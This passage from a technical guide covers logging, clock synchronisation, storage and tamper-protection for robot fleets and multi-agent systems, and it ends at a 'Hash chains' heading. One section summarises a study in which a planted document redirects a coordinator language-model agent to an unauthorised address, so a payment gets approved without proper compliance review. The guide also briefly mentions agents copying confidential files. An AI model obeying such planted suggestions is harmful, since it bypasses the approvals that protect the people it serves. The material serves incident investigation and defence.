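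Two moves with the same environment step number still have an order if the software carries them out one after the other. In the partially observable stochastic game model, all agents observe together and act together. But Terry and colleagues argue that simulator code normally updates one agent at a time, and that programmers who think of the moves as simultaneous can easily introduce errors that depend on the order of the updates.

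In their simplest example, two agents, Alice and Bob, both try to step into the same square. Alice gets it because she comes first in the program's list. Bob chose his move from an observation that the program took before Alice moved, so it was out of date when his move came up. A log that recorded the moves as simultaneous would show Bob choosing an empty square and failing to enter it, but not why.

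An open-source version of Cleanup, a game in which agents clean a polluted river, had an error that nobody noticed for years. Each agent can fire a cleaning beam that travels up to five tiles and stops at the first dirty tile. The program fires the beams in a fixed order, so the result can depend on which agent is labeled "agent 1" and which "agent 2". Terry and colleagues describe a case in which two agents fire at a near and a far dirty tile. With one labeling, the first beam cleans the near tile, and the second passes over it and cleans the far one. If the agents keep their positions and actions but swap labels, the far tile stays dirty.

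In Cleanup, the same positions and the same two actions left the river in different states because the program fired the beams in a different order. Chance played no part. In the formal model, the current state and the joint action explain the next state apart from chance, but here the firing order was also needed. If the order is fixed, the simulator can store it once in the run manifest, but if it varies, the logger has to store it at every step.

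The order of moves can also attach rewards to the wrong events. In Pursuit, eight learning agents chase 30 evaders that move at random, and each pursuer that helps surround an evader receives a reward of 5. The program moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and then checked for captures. Pursuers could therefore surround an evader but receive nothing because it moved away before the check. Having the evaders move second was a legitimate design choice, but it made the reward for the pursuers' actions depend partly on the evaders' random moves.

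Terry and colleagues removed the random part of the reward by swapping two lines of code. They trained agents four times with the change and four times without it. With the Ape-X DQN learning algorithm, the changed version did better every time and earned 22.03% more total reward on average. With PPO, another algorithm, the gain was 16.12%. Four runs is a small sample, and the percentages come from one game. The more general problem for an investigator is that the old reward log would contain a zero for a well-executed encirclement, just as it would for a bad one.

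Terry and colleagues' remedy is a model in which agents take turns. Each agent observes the environment and acts, changing it before the next agent's turn. The environment can also take a turn, for example to move the evaders randomly. They prove that every game in this form has an equivalent partially observable stochastic game, and vice versa. The simultaneous model can therefore represent all of these cases, but a log built on it tends to leave out the order of events.

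PettingZoo keeps the rewards that result from the most recent action, so logging them after every turn records which agent's move produced which reward. An agent's total for the step is complete only once all the others have acted, so a total logged before then will omit any rewards caused by the remaining agents.

Terry and colleagues limit their claim about ordering errors to simulators that advance in steps, and note that such errors can't occur in a physical environment with continuous time. Two robots that head for the same square metre of floor arrive in a definite order, regardless of the software. A central program that grants robots permission to enter a junction could still give priority to whichever robot comes first in its list. In a warehouse, the real order is hard to measure because each robot records the time from its own clock.

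### Clock skew and its stated error

Each computer keeps time with a quartz crystal. Kessler's *Time and State in Distributed Systems* explains that these crystals run at slightly different rates, so the clocks gradually drift apart. Suppose that robot 23 in the invented fleet is driving at 2 metres a second and its clock is 50 milliseconds behind the ceiling cameras' clock. An investigator who takes a time from the robot's log and looks up the camera frame for that time will see the robot 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 metres from where it was when it made the log entry. This is twice the cameras' own maximum position error of 0.05 metres.

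The same skew can reverse the logged order of two decisions. Robot 23 turns into a narrow aisle at 14:20:05.000, and robot 30 turns in from the other end 30 milliseconds later. If robot 30's clock is 50 milliseconds behind, it stamps its decision 14:20:04.980. Robot 30 then appears first in the merged log by 20 milliseconds, and an investigator applying a first-come rule would blame robot 23 for entering an occupied aisle.

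A machine can correct its clock by requesting the time from a time server and allowing for the reply's delay. Suppose robot 30 sends a request at 4.000 seconds by its own clock and, at 4.020, receives a reply giving the server's time as 4.060. The exchange took 20 milliseconds. If the reply took half of that, the server's clock now reads 4.070, and robot 30 is 50 milliseconds behind. But the reply could have taken anything from 0 to 20 milliseconds, so this estimate could be off by up to 10 milliseconds in either direction.

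The log should store that error along with the estimate, because the error determines which events an investigator can put in order. If robots 23 and 30 have both just corrected their clocks to within 10 milliseconds of the server's, the two clocks differ by at most 20 milliseconds. The order of two decisions is then certain if their timestamps are 30 milliseconds apart, but a timeline should list it as unknown if they are only 15 milliseconds apart.

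How long a clock correction lasts depends on how fast the clocks drift. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, put the rate error of a typical crystal clock at about one part in a million. An unsigned online summary of his paper, *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events*, gives tens of parts in a million, enough for two machines to differ by seconds within a day. Another 10 milliseconds of skew would make the order of the two decisions uncertain again. If the clocks drift in opposite directions, that takes about 83 minutes at one part in a million each, and just over four minutes at 20 parts in a million each. An operator would do better to measure the fleet's own clocks than to rely on either figure.

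*The meaning of “time” in a distributed system* (Anderson, 2007) lists several established methods for synchronizing clocks, including Cristian's algorithm, the Berkeley algorithm and the Network Time Protocol (NTP). According to the unsigned summary, ordinary machines using NTP typically stay synchronized to within a few milliseconds. That would be accurate enough for most questions about the warehouse. Synchronization may be less accurate over a crowded wireless network, and an investigator can check this only if the robots logged their measured clock errors.

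Clock corrections can also disturb the order of events. If software sets a robot's clock back by 50 milliseconds, an event on that robot can get an earlier timestamp than the one before it. The log should include every correction, and each robot should number its entries or use a timer that never runs backwards.

### Logical and vector clocks

Lamport showed how to order some events without any clock time. In his definition, event a happened before event b in any of these cases:

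- both events belong to the same process (here, one agent's software) and a came first;
- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt;
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. This means only that neither could have affected the other through the events and messages in the record, so concurrent events may still be minutes apart.

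A logical clock is a counter that numbers events consistently with this order. Each agent increases its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. The receiver moves its own counter past the attached value if necessary. An event that happened before another then always has the lower number. A lower number doesn't prove that an event happened first, though, because an agent that has had few events and received no messages will have a low counter however late it acts.

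A vector clock removes this ambiguity by having each agent keep a list of counters, one for every agent. An agent adds one to its own counter at each event and sends the whole list with each message. The receiver compares that list with its own, keeps the higher value for each counter, and then adds one to its own counter. One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower.

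Suppose that in the invented collision, robot 12 changed its route because robot 31 had stalled. All counters start at zero shortly before the events in the table, and each vector lists the counters for robots 7, 12 and 31, in that order.

| Event | Logical clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 31 stalls | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Robot 31 sends "aisle blocked" to robot 12 | 2 | (0, 0, 2) |
| Robot 12 receives "aisle blocked" | 3 | (0, 1, 2) |
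| Robot 12 chooses a route through the junction | 4 | (0, 2, 2) |
| Robot 12 sends "entering junction" to robot 7 | 5 | (0, 3, 2) |
| Robot 7 chooses "forward" | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Robot 7 receives "entering junction" | 6 | (2, 3, 2) |

The vectors put robot 31's stall before robot 12's choice of route, because (0, 0, 1) is no higher than (0, 2, 2) in any position. The stall could therefore have influenced the choice, but showing that it did needs other evidence. Robot 7's choice, (1, 0, 0), is concurrent with robot 12 sending the warning, (0, 3, 2), because each vector is higher than the other in at least one position. Robot 7 therefore chose "forward" without having received the warning, rather than ignoring it.

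Robot 12 must have chosen its route before robot 7 made its choice, because robot 12's corner was already in robot 7's scan. The logical clock would mislead an investigator here, because it gives robot 7's choice the number 1 and robot 12's the number 4. Lamport breaks ties between equal numbers with an arbitrary ranking of the processes to get a complete order of all events, but he notes that this order is not unique, since two valid sets of counters can produce different sequences. In a later comment on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, he compared this to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have affected the other.

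Vector clocks are more precise, but they also fail on robot 12's corner. They classify robot 12's choice of route and robot 7's choice as concurrent, although the corner had already changed robot 7's observation. The influence passed through the physical world, not through a message carrying a counter. Lamport describes the same failure when someone issues a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who issues a second request on another computer. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call.

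Lamport offers two solutions. People can enter the missing order by hand, for instance by passing on the time of the first request during the phone call, or the system can use physical clocks that agree closely enough. Robots that can see, block and push each other need physical clocks. They also need these clocks to measure durations, because a vector clock can show that a warning arrived after a decision but not whether there was still enough time to brake.

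For agents that interact only through messages and files, a vector clock can be nearly enough to order events, if each saved file includes its writer's counters for the next reader. But a vector clock needs an entry for each agent, and there may be nobody who has a full list of the members in a group of language-model agents. Message identifiers work without such a list.

### Joining separate logs

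Each message needs an identifier that the sender and the receiver both log, along with the sender, the intended receiver and the actual receiver. It also needs a parent identifier, which identifies the message or decision that prompted it. In the invented fleet, the parent of robot 12's "entering junction" would be robot 12's choice of route, and the parent of that choice would be robot 31's "aisle blocked". An investigator can start from robot 7's log and follow the parents through three logs back to a stalled robot in another aisle, even if the logs' clocks disagree.

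A sender's entry with no matching receipt suggests a lost message. When both entries exist, they can also reveal clock skew. If robot 12 logs sending a message at 14:27:11.500 and robot 7 logs receiving it at 14:27:11.470, robot 7's clock must be at least 30 milliseconds behind robot 12's, because a message can't arrive before it is sent.

A received message can wait in a queue for several steps before it enters the policy's observation, and a language-model agent may disregard a message it receives. The log therefore needs an entry for the decision in which the agent first used the message, with that message recorded as a parent.

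Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, tested how much links of this kind help in finding a responsible agent. They studied groups of language-model agents that find each other and exchange messages and results through three protocols: Agent2Agent (A2A), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS).

In one simulated case, a $50,000 transfer requires compliance approval. The authorised route runs from a coordinator to a compliance agent and then to a payment agent. A fourth agent, the route advisor, returns a document that suggests a different address for the next message. The coordinator treats the suggestion as an instruction and sends its request to that unauthorised address. The assessment that comes back changes the payment's status from "pending review" to "approved". The A2A records contain the document, the messages and the approval, but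 they do not link the wrong address to the advisor's document. With that link, an investigator could attribute the suggestion to the advisor and the decision to follow it to the coordinator.

The full set has 975 pairs of tasks in finance, healthcare, logistics, research and travel. The two versions in each pair have the same goal, roles, tools and starting data. In the malicious version, one legitimate participant changes something it controls, such as its description of its own services. Liu and colleagues ran every pair with three different language models.

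Each harmful run had two sets of evidence. The first contained the protocol's native records. The second contained those records plus links between the selection of a participant, the delivery of a message, its use by the receiving agent and the later effects. A language model then named the responsible agents from each set, using the same prompt both times. It did not see the correct answers, which were used only for scoring.

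The score, F₁, combines precision (the share of named agents that were responsible) with recall (the share of responsible agents that the model named). If one agent is responsible and the model names it and one other, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F₁ is about 0.67.

| Protocol | Native records | With cross-agent links |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
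| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

A2A messages have identifiers for the message, the task and the wider context, but A2A's native records scored only 20%. They described each exchange separately and left out why the coordinator had selected a participant and what the receiving agent did with the result. ANP's records covered identity checks and calls but did not link a result to the agent that used it. BCS scored highest because a central service routes the messages and logs who belongs to which session. However, it scored 11.1% in cases where the wrong participant had obtained a role, because the records linked that participant to the session but left out why it had been selected.

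The same experiments give a reason to log an agent's use of a message separately from its delivery. In one group of ANP attacks, which tried to pass off a remote agent's message as authoritative, between 89.1% and 97.3% succeeded at delivery. Only 7.1% to 19.4% of those changed the outcome, depending on the language model. An investigator who found a malicious message in the log and looked no further would usually have blamed it for an outcome it did not cause.

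The gap between 29.7% and 95.5% probably overstates what identifiers alone would achieve. The linked evidence also included material such as the agents' outputs and the context they worked from, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the links from that of the extra content. Liu and colleagues also designed both the attacks and the links, and tested them on mostly sequential tasks without colluding agents. Their tests had a planted culprit, so they do not show how much the links would help when an incident begins with several ordinary decisions, as the warehouse collision may have done.

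## How much to store: volume, sampling and triggers

In the invented fleet, a step record with its times and identifiers takes up 1,152 bytes.

| Part of the record | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Observation, including the raw scan | 512 |
| Recurrent state (128 numbers of 4 bytes each) | 512 |
| Probabilities of the five actions | 20 |
| Chosen action, filter's command and measured movement | 4 |
| Reward components, or the inputs for calculating them later | 12 |
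| Identifiers and times | 92 |

Forty robots that each write ten records a second produce 460,800 bytes a second, or 39.8 GB a day. Over 183 days, roughly the shortest retention period that some laws allow, this adds up to about 7.3 TB, which fits on a single large hard drive. *Robo-DM* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for managing robot data, puts the price of keeping 8.9 TB on Google Cloud at $172 a month. At that rate, storing the fleet's 7.3 TB would cost about $140 a month, so the operator has little reason to discard any of it.

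One uncompressed colour camera image of 84 × 84 pixels takes up 21,168 bytes, about 18 times as much as the rest of the record. Storing one in every record would add about 732 GB a day and raise the monthly bill for 183 days of data to about $2,700. The robots would also have to send 71 megabits a second over the warehouse's wireless network.

Training in a simulator can produce far more data because simulated time can run faster than real time. At 1,000 times real speed, the same 40 robots would produce 39.8 TB of records a day, excluding images.

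### Making the records smaller

The table shows the daily saving from each of several methods when used alone. The savings for images are based on the compression ratios that Chen and colleagues measured on the dataset with the smallest images in their comparison.

| Method | Saving a day | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Write the shared state once per step instead of in all 40 records | 43.1 GB | The state for all 40 robots, if one entry fails |
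| Store only changes in the observation, with a complete one every 100 steps | 12.6 GB | Up to ten seconds of observations, if one entry fails |
| Use two bytes per number instead of four in the observation and recurrent state | 17.7 GB | Small differences between values |
| Save the recurrent state every 100 steps | 17.5 GB | The memory at the other 99 steps, unless software can recompute it |
| Compress images without loss | 470 GB | Nothing, but reading takes longer |
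| Compress images with loss | 691 GB | Fine detail |

The first row covers data outside the 1,152 bytes. Suppose the ceiling cameras' estimate of the state takes 32 bytes per robot, or 1,280 bytes for the fleet. Storing the whole fleet's estimate in every robot's step record would add 44.2 GB a day, while storing it once per step in a shared entry would add 1.1 GB.

Logs of language-model agents can be reduced in a similar way. The software around the model often resends the whole conversation with each call. If each of 100 calls adds 10 kB of text, a logger that stores every input in full writes 50.5 MB, although the run contains only 1 MB of different text. The logger can instead store each piece of text once and, for each call, list the pieces it contained. The list is needed because the software may have dropped or shortened old messages, and without it an investigator would think the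 agent still had the missing information.

Storing only changes works well for observations because much of their content repeats. The 12.6 GB figure is based on the assumption that 96 of the 128 numbers in an observation, such as the next stop and the order number, stay the same from one step to the next. Software rebuilds each observation by starting from the last complete one and applying the changes in order, so an unreadable entry makes the entries after it useless until the next complete observation.

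The common two-byte format for decimals keeps about three significant digits. It would store a distance of 5.55 metres to within a few millimetres, which is accurate enough for a person reading the log. Counters and clock times need a format that keeps them exact. Above 32,768, the values that the two-byte format can store are 32 apart, so step 52,308, in which robot 7 chose to enter the junction, would be recorded as step 52,320, two steps after the collision.

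Coarse values have already caused a dispute over a study of car crashes. The study used data from event data recorders, which store the last seconds before a crash. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, discusses the study. SAE, an engineering association, objected that some early recorders registered steering only when the driver turned the wheel by more than 16 degrees, and that the study assumed the driver hadn't steered if there was no reading. NHTSA defended the study's results but agreed that a smaller turn could matter, depending on the car's speed.

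Saving the recurrent state every 100 steps brings the fleet's total down to 22.3 GB a day. Investigators can recompute the states in between only if the computation gives exactly the same result as it did on the robot and the log keeps every observation at its original precision. An operator who uses this method therefore can't safely round observations or, if the policy uses the camera, store lossy images.

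### Compressing with and without loss

Lossless compression shortens repeated patterns and allows the original data to be recovered exactly, so how much it saves depends on how repetitive the data is. *XLand-100B* (2024), which describes a large reinforcement-learning dataset, reports that gzip reduced almost 5 TB to about 600 GB, a factor of roughly eight. (The paper also gives a factor of 15, which doesn't match those sizes.) The dataset's observations describe coloured tiles, and giving each combination of tile and colour a single number halved their size. Laser readings have random noise in their last digits, so they would probably shrink much less.

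Lossless compression slows reading. Sampling from the XLand dataset took about eight times as long with gzip as without compression, and dividing the data into suitably sized blocks reduced this to twice as long. The delay hardly matters to an investigator reading one afternoon's records from start to finish, but it would noticeably lengthen a search through six months of records for similar near misses.

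Compressing images saves the most storage, but whether to accept lossy compression is the hardest choice. Chen and colleagues compared their format with RLDS, Google's format for reinforcement-learning data, on four sets of recordings from robot arms. The set with the smallest images, at 128 × 128 pixels, shrank from 4.67 GB to 1.67 GB with lossless compression and to 0.26 GB with lossy video compression. Another set, with one camera at 480 × 640 pixels, shrank from 387 GB to 115 GB with lossless compression and to 5.3 GB with lossy. Lossy compression thus reduced the first set by a factor of 18 and the second by a factor of 73, so the "up to 70x" in the paper's summary would be a poor guide for the fleet's small images.

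Lossy compression seems to do little harm to training, but it can remove details that an investigator needs. Chen and colleagues compressed a policy's training data by a factor of 75 without reducing the policy's accuracy. In *V-CAGE* (2026), robot-control models trained on heavily compressed video and on raw video had success rates within four percentage points of each other on each of four tasks. Training averages over a huge number of images, so an error in any one of them has little effect, whereas an investigator may depend on a single image. In an 84 × 84 picture, the corner of robot 12 that sticks out from behind the shelf might be three pixels wide, and video compression saves space by smoothing over such details. Even if the corner survives, a policy that receives the altered image may give "forward" a different probability from the one it gave during the incident.

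Converting a log to another format can also lose data, even without compression. Chen and colleagues had to leave one dataset out of their file-size comparison for the LeRobot format because the converter omitted the depth images and some of the action data. An operator should check that a converted log still has every field before deleting the original.

### Sampling whole episodes

When training produces 39.8 TB of logs a day, the operator has to choose which steps to keep. If the logger keeps each step independently with a probability of 10%, it has a 0.1⁵ chance, or 1 in 100,000, of preserving a given five-step sequence. Keeping 10% of whole episodes instead takes the same space and raises that chance to 1 in 10. Both samples give about equally good averages, but an investigator can hardly use scattered steps to follow a chain of decisions.

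The same arithmetic applies across robots. If each robot's logger independently samples 10% of episodes, the chance of having logs from both robot 7 and robot 12 for a given episode is one in 100, and the chance of also having robot 31's is one in 1,000. The loggers should therefore all sample the same episodes, for instance by calculating the choice from a shared episode number.

Operators of large internet services face this problem when they trace one user's request through many computers. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Benefit of Hindsight* that tracing systems usually keep either all of a request's data or none, because a fragment is of little use for diagnosis. They commonly use head sampling, which decides at the start of a request whether to trace it. Jaeger, a widely used tracing program, keeps 0.1% of requests by default, and some services keep as few as 0.001%.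 At these rates, the system will almost never record a failure that affects one request in a million.

Tail sampling waits until the end to decide what to keep, when the system can check for errors, but every computer must first record and send everything. Zhang and colleagues measured up to 200 MB a second of extra network traffic per machine, and in one test the traced application handled only half as many requests. Tail sampling would be easy for the warehouse robots, which each produce 11.5 kB a second without images. It is easier still in a simulator, where the training program can write an episode to temporary storage and delete it if nothing went wrong.

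Keeping only the bad episodes leaves no record of how the policy normally behaves. A random sample of the other episodes provides one, but the stored data still overstates how often failures happen. Suppose that 20 of 10,020 training episodes contain a collision, and the operator keeps those 20 and a random 1% of the rest. Then 17% of the stored episodes (20 out of 120) contain a collision, although the real rate was 0.2%. An investigator can correct for this if the logger records why it kept each episode and with what probability.

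### Ring buffers

A ring buffer lets a robot record every step but permanently store only the steps around a trigger. Like a replay buffer in training, it overwrites its oldest records once it is full. A buffer that holds 60 seconds at ten steps a second needs 600 slots per robot. When a trigger fires, the robot keeps recording for, say, ten more seconds, then copies the whole buffer to permanent storage. The copy covers the 50 seconds before the trigger and the ten after it.

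Sixty seconds of logs from the entire fleet take up 27.6 MB without images and 536 MB with them. Each robot's share with images is 13.4 MB, which is very little memory even for a cheap onboard computer.

Zhang and colleagues built a tracing system called Hindsight around the same idea. They argue that writing a record into a computer's own memory adds little overhead, and that most of the overhead comes from sending, processing and storing it. In their tests, recording a piece of trace data took nanoseconds, and the system gathered the relevant records within tens of milliseconds of detecting a symptom.

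The trigger usually fires on one machine, while the relevant records are in the memory of several. Hindsight has each request leave a trail of the machines it visited, so that the trigger can retrieve the records from those machines. In the warehouse, a trail of messages would miss robot 12's corner, just as vector clocks do. It is simpler to have a trigger on one robot make all 40 save their buffers, which takes 536 MB.

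A trigger has to reach each robot before the robot's buffer overwrites the evidence. Zhang and colleagues call the time between writing a record and overwriting it the "event horizon", and consider tens of seconds enough for computers that share triggers almost at once. On a crowded wireless network, a trigger might reach a robot 20 seconds late, when a 60-second buffer contains only the last 40 seconds before the collision.

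### Choosing the trigger

In the United States, the standard trigger for a car's recorder is a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A warehouse operator using this threshold would not record a robot hitting a wall at 1.5 metres a second, because even stopping dead would change the robot's speed by only 5.4 km/h.

The threshold has a similar weakness in cars. One commenter on NHTSA's rule pointed out that the threshold may miss a collision with a pedestrian, who is too light to slow a car much. Two insurance research bodies suggested adding automatic emergency braking as a trigger, which would also capture some near misses. NHTSA did not change the threshold because the rule dealt only with the recording period and sampling rate.

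The right threshold depends on how much storage false alarms use. For the fleet, 100 false alarms a day would take up 2.8 GB without images and 54 GB with them, so the operator can use a sensitive trigger. A faulty contact switch that fires every minute is more dangerous, because its recordings may fill the storage and overwrite the recording of a real collision. In cars, the recorder has to lock the data from a crash in which an airbag deployed, so that later events can't overwrite it. A fleet could do the same for any event with confirmed contact.

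A trigger should also not depend on the component whose failure it needs to catch. In the invented collision, a trigger based on the safety filter's interventions would not have fired, because the filter had the same wrong distance as the policy. A trigger based on the ceiling cameras could have fired when two robots came within 20 centimetres of each other. CSIRO intends its black box for near misses as well as accidents, but what counts as a near miss depends on the use. Other reasonable triggers for the fleet are a sudden stop, loss of contact with a robot, and a button for warehouse staff, although a 60-second buffer will have overwritten the incident if someone takes two minutes to reach the button.

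Some failures don't activate any trigger. Two robots may repeatedly give way to each other in an aisle until their orders are late, without touching or braking hard. A group of language-model agents may copy confidential files during apparently ordinary work, and nobody may notice for weeks. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to failures that a program can detect and whose effects appear soon after the cause. For other failures, an investigator depends on continuous records or on a random sample that happens to include the relevant events.

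### How long the window should be

Regulators have had to decide how many seconds of data a vehicle's event data recorder should keep from before a crash. The recorder holds the latest readings in temporary memory and copies them to permanent memory when a crash occurs. The US rules of 2006 required five seconds of data at two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which raises the number of readings from 11 to 201 for each of seven quantities, such as speed, braking and steering.

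The change followed a study by Virginia Tech researchers, who found that five-second recordings often began after the driver had started to react. The recordings missed the start of the steering movement in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. The researchers then used continuous recordings from cars in everyday traffic to measure how long the drivers' actions lasted.

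| Type of crash | Recording needed for half of cases | Recording needed for 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Intersection | 12.6 to 15.1 s | 16.0 to 18.6 s |
| Leaving the road | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

A driver can press and release the brake in under half a second, so a recorder that takes two readings a second may miss it. Taking ten readings a second makes this less likely. The recorder also doesn't read the brake and steering at exactly the same moment, and the higher rate makes it easier to tell which came first.

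Manufacturers were not convinced. General Motors said the eight seconds it already recorded were more than sufficient. SAE argued that the extra time would nearly always show steady driving, and that the study had measured how drivers behave rather than what causes crashes. NHTSA replied that driver error is often the cause, so investigators need to see where the driver's actions began. The study supports NHTSA on the narrower point that a five-second recording often misses the start of those actions. Nobody has shown how many investigations would have reached a different conclusion with 20 seconds, and NHTSA could not quantify the safety benefit.

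NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May after petitions from the industry, keeps the technical requirements, including the longer recording, but delays them. They will apply to 25% of a manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. The amendment took effect on 17 June, and *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash Data Protocols* (Haling, 2026) gave the same dates in late October. US law doesn't require cars to have recorders, although NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had one. According to SAE, the rules in the European Union, China, Japan, Korea and Russia require at least five seconds of recording at two readings a second.

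A fleet operator could use the same method to choose its own window, though the study's 20 seconds may not suit a fleet. It could stage collisions in a simulator, measure the time from the first abnormal event to the impact, and choose a window that covers 90% of cases. If robot 31 stalled 92 seconds before robots 7 and 12 collided, a 60-second buffer would show robot 12 on an unusual route but not the stall that sent it there. A five-minute buffer with images would include the stall and need only 67 MB per robot. Robot 12's brake may have been wearing down for six weeks, which is too long for any buffer to cover.

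### The cost of writing

Storing a record takes time as well as space. With an immediate write, the software waits until the storage device confirms that it has the data. Suppose this usually takes 2 milliseconds but occasionally takes 150 because the device is reorganising its memory. Robot 7 has 100 milliseconds for each step, so a delay that long would make it miss a decision and travel 22 centimetres on an old command, which could cause a collision.

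With a buffered write, the control software leaves each record in memory and carries on while a separate program writes the accumulated records to storage, perhaps once a second. This removes the delay, but a loss of power erases any records still in memory. Robot 7 hit robot 12 one second after choosing "forward". If the impact cut its power, the log could be missing the records from that choice to the collision.

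Even a record that the logging program has written can be lost if the power fails, because the operating system holds data in its own buffer, often for several seconds, before sending it to the storage device. The record survives if only the logging program crashes. To be sure the record is stored, the program has to tell the operating system to send the data to the device and wait for confirmation, which it can do without holding up the control software.

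Cars solve the power problem with capacitors, which store enough electricity to finish copying the readings after a crash cuts off the battery. These capacitors were behind one of the main objections to the longer recording. According to NHTSA, suppliers warned that more data takes longer to write, which may require larger or additional capacitors and therefore a new circuit board and housing. The extra data is small by the fleet's standards, at 1,330 more readings per crash, and NHTSA put the total cost at between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle.

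The hypothetical robots would need backup power for longer if they also saved images. At a writing speed of 10 MB a second, a robot could save 60 seconds of records in 0.07 seconds, but saving the images too would take 1.3 seconds in total. It should write the records first and then the images, starting with the most recent, in case the backup power runs out early.

Compression also takes computing time from the robot's other software. Chen and colleagues avoid this by storing the raw data and compressing it after recording ends. A warehouse robot could compress its data while it charges. An eight-hour shift of uncompressed images takes 6.1 GB, which fits on a small memory card.

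The designer must also decide what happens when data arrives faster than the device can write it. The logger can make the control software wait, or it can discard records. For a moving robot, discarding is safer, provided the logger records how many it discards. Without that number, investigators could find the gap from the robot's step count but couldn't tell that an overloaded logger caused it.

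### A tiered scheme for the fleet

The hypothetical operator could keep all the numeric data for half a year and be much more selective with images. The table assumes 20 triggers a day, each saving 60 seconds of data from all 40 robots. It also assumes that the policy doesn't use the camera images, so lossy compression won't interfere with recomputing the recurrent state.

| Tier | Volume a day | Kept for | Total |
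|---|---|---|---|
| All step records and the shared state, with the recurrent state every 100 steps | 23.4 GB | 183 days | 4.28 TB |
| The recurrent state at all other steps | 17.5 GB | 7 days | 0.12 TB |
| All images, with lossy compression at 18 to 1 | 40.6 GB | 14 days | 0.57 TB |
| Triggered recordings, with original images and every recurrent state | 10.7 GB | 183 days | 1.96 TB |
| All tiers | 92.2 GB | | 6.9 TB |

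Keeping everything uncompressed for 183 days would take about 141 TB. The scheme needs roughly 5% of that space, which would cost about $130 a month at the price that Chen and colleagues quote. Keeping complete recurrent states for seven days gives the operator time to check that recomputed values match the stored ones exactly. If they don't, the first tier must keep the recurrent state at every step, which adds another 3.1 TB.

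After the collision, an investigator would have the original images from all 40 robots for the last 50 seconds. Robot 31's stall, 92 seconds before the impact, falls outside that recording, but the step records and the compressed images both cover it. To investigate the brake, the investigator could use six months of step records to compare what robot 12's policy chose with what its wheels did. Coverage is weakest for a failure that set off no trigger and that nobody reported within two weeks, because all the images of it would be gone.

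## Protecting the record against loss and tampering

The operator of the invented fleet stores 34.56 million step records a day and keeps them for six months. Before using them to explain the collision between robots 7 and 12, an investigator has to check that they are complete, unchanged and accurate. These need separate checks, because an unchanged log can still lack an hour of entries or contain an hour of readings from a broken sensor.

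### Four faults and their safeguards

A log entry may be missing because no software wrote it or because it disappeared afterwards. An entry may also be wrong because someone changed it later or because it was false from the start.

| Fault | Example in the invented fleet | Main safeguard | What the safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written | The logger has no entry for staff who push a robot by hand | A recorder at a point that every action has to pass | Anything that takes another route |
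| Lost | A power cut erases entries that robot 7 had not yet saved | Sequence numbers, regular "still running" entries and a second copy | The content of missing entries, if they never reached the second copy |
| Altered later | A faulty maintenance script changes a movement of 30 mm to 0 | A hash chain or Merkle tree whose latest value is held elsewhere | Changes made before that value left the machine |
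| False when written | A wheel slips, and its sensor reports movement that did not happen | Comparison with independent records | Errors that the records share |

None of these examples involves bad intent. An entry is false only if it misreports the event it describes. Robot 7's record of an average distance of 5.55 metres is true because its policy did receive that number. The record would be false if it labelled the number "distance to nearest obstacle", because robot 12 was 1.5 metres away.

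An otherwise intact log entry can be missing a single field. In *Auditable Agents*, a position paper on language-model agents, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. Because a log can include every relevant action but almost none of the necessary fields, they measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields that each recorded action has.

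They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the system obeyed it, however many events the log holds. For example, if the warehouse forbids robots to enter an occupied junction but no entry shows whether a junction was occupied, six months of records would not show whether robot 7 broke the rule.

### Finding gaps

If a recorder numbers its entries, a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. When robot 12's log jumps from entry 88,140 to entry 88,151, ten entries are missing. The recorder has to assign the number as it captures the event, before storing or sending it. If the storage server assigned the numbers on arrival, entries that never arrived would leave no gap. Step numbers alone aren't enough, because a log also contains messages, reboots and clock corrections, which can occur between steps.

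Numbering log messages in sequence and detecting missing ones is well established in ordinary computing. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) specifies a way to do this for syslog, a common system for collecting log messages from computers.

A gap in the sequence numbers appears only when a later entry arrives, so the numbers can't show that the *last* entries are missing. They also can't show whether an agent is idle or its recorder has crashed. This matters less for a robot that writes ten records a second, because an operator would soon notice if the records stopped. But a language-model agent may write nothing for 20 minutes while it waits for a program to finish.

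Regular "still running" entries distinguish these cases. If the recorder writes one every ten seconds and the last is from 10:07:30, it stopped or lost its connection before 10:07:40, so the investigator knows when the record became unreliable. This adds 8,640 entries a day, which is negligible next to a robot's 864,000 step records.

A "still running" entry should contain the latest sequence number, the number of entries the recorder has discarded, and a count for each type of input. The counts are needed because a recorder can keep running after its connection to a camera has failed. If the entry shows 600 actions and no images in the last minute, the operator can see that the images are missing.

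Even with these entries, an investigator may not know whether an approval or second attempt missing from the log never happened or wasn't recorded. Nian, Yuan and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of an agent's work, but consider the problem unsolved.

An investigator who finds a gap in the record needs a second copy to restore the missing entries. Without images, the records are small enough for each robot to send them to a server as well as store them itself. If a crash then destroyed robot 7's storage, the investigator would lose only the entries that had not left the robot, such as those still in a buffer.

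### Hash chains

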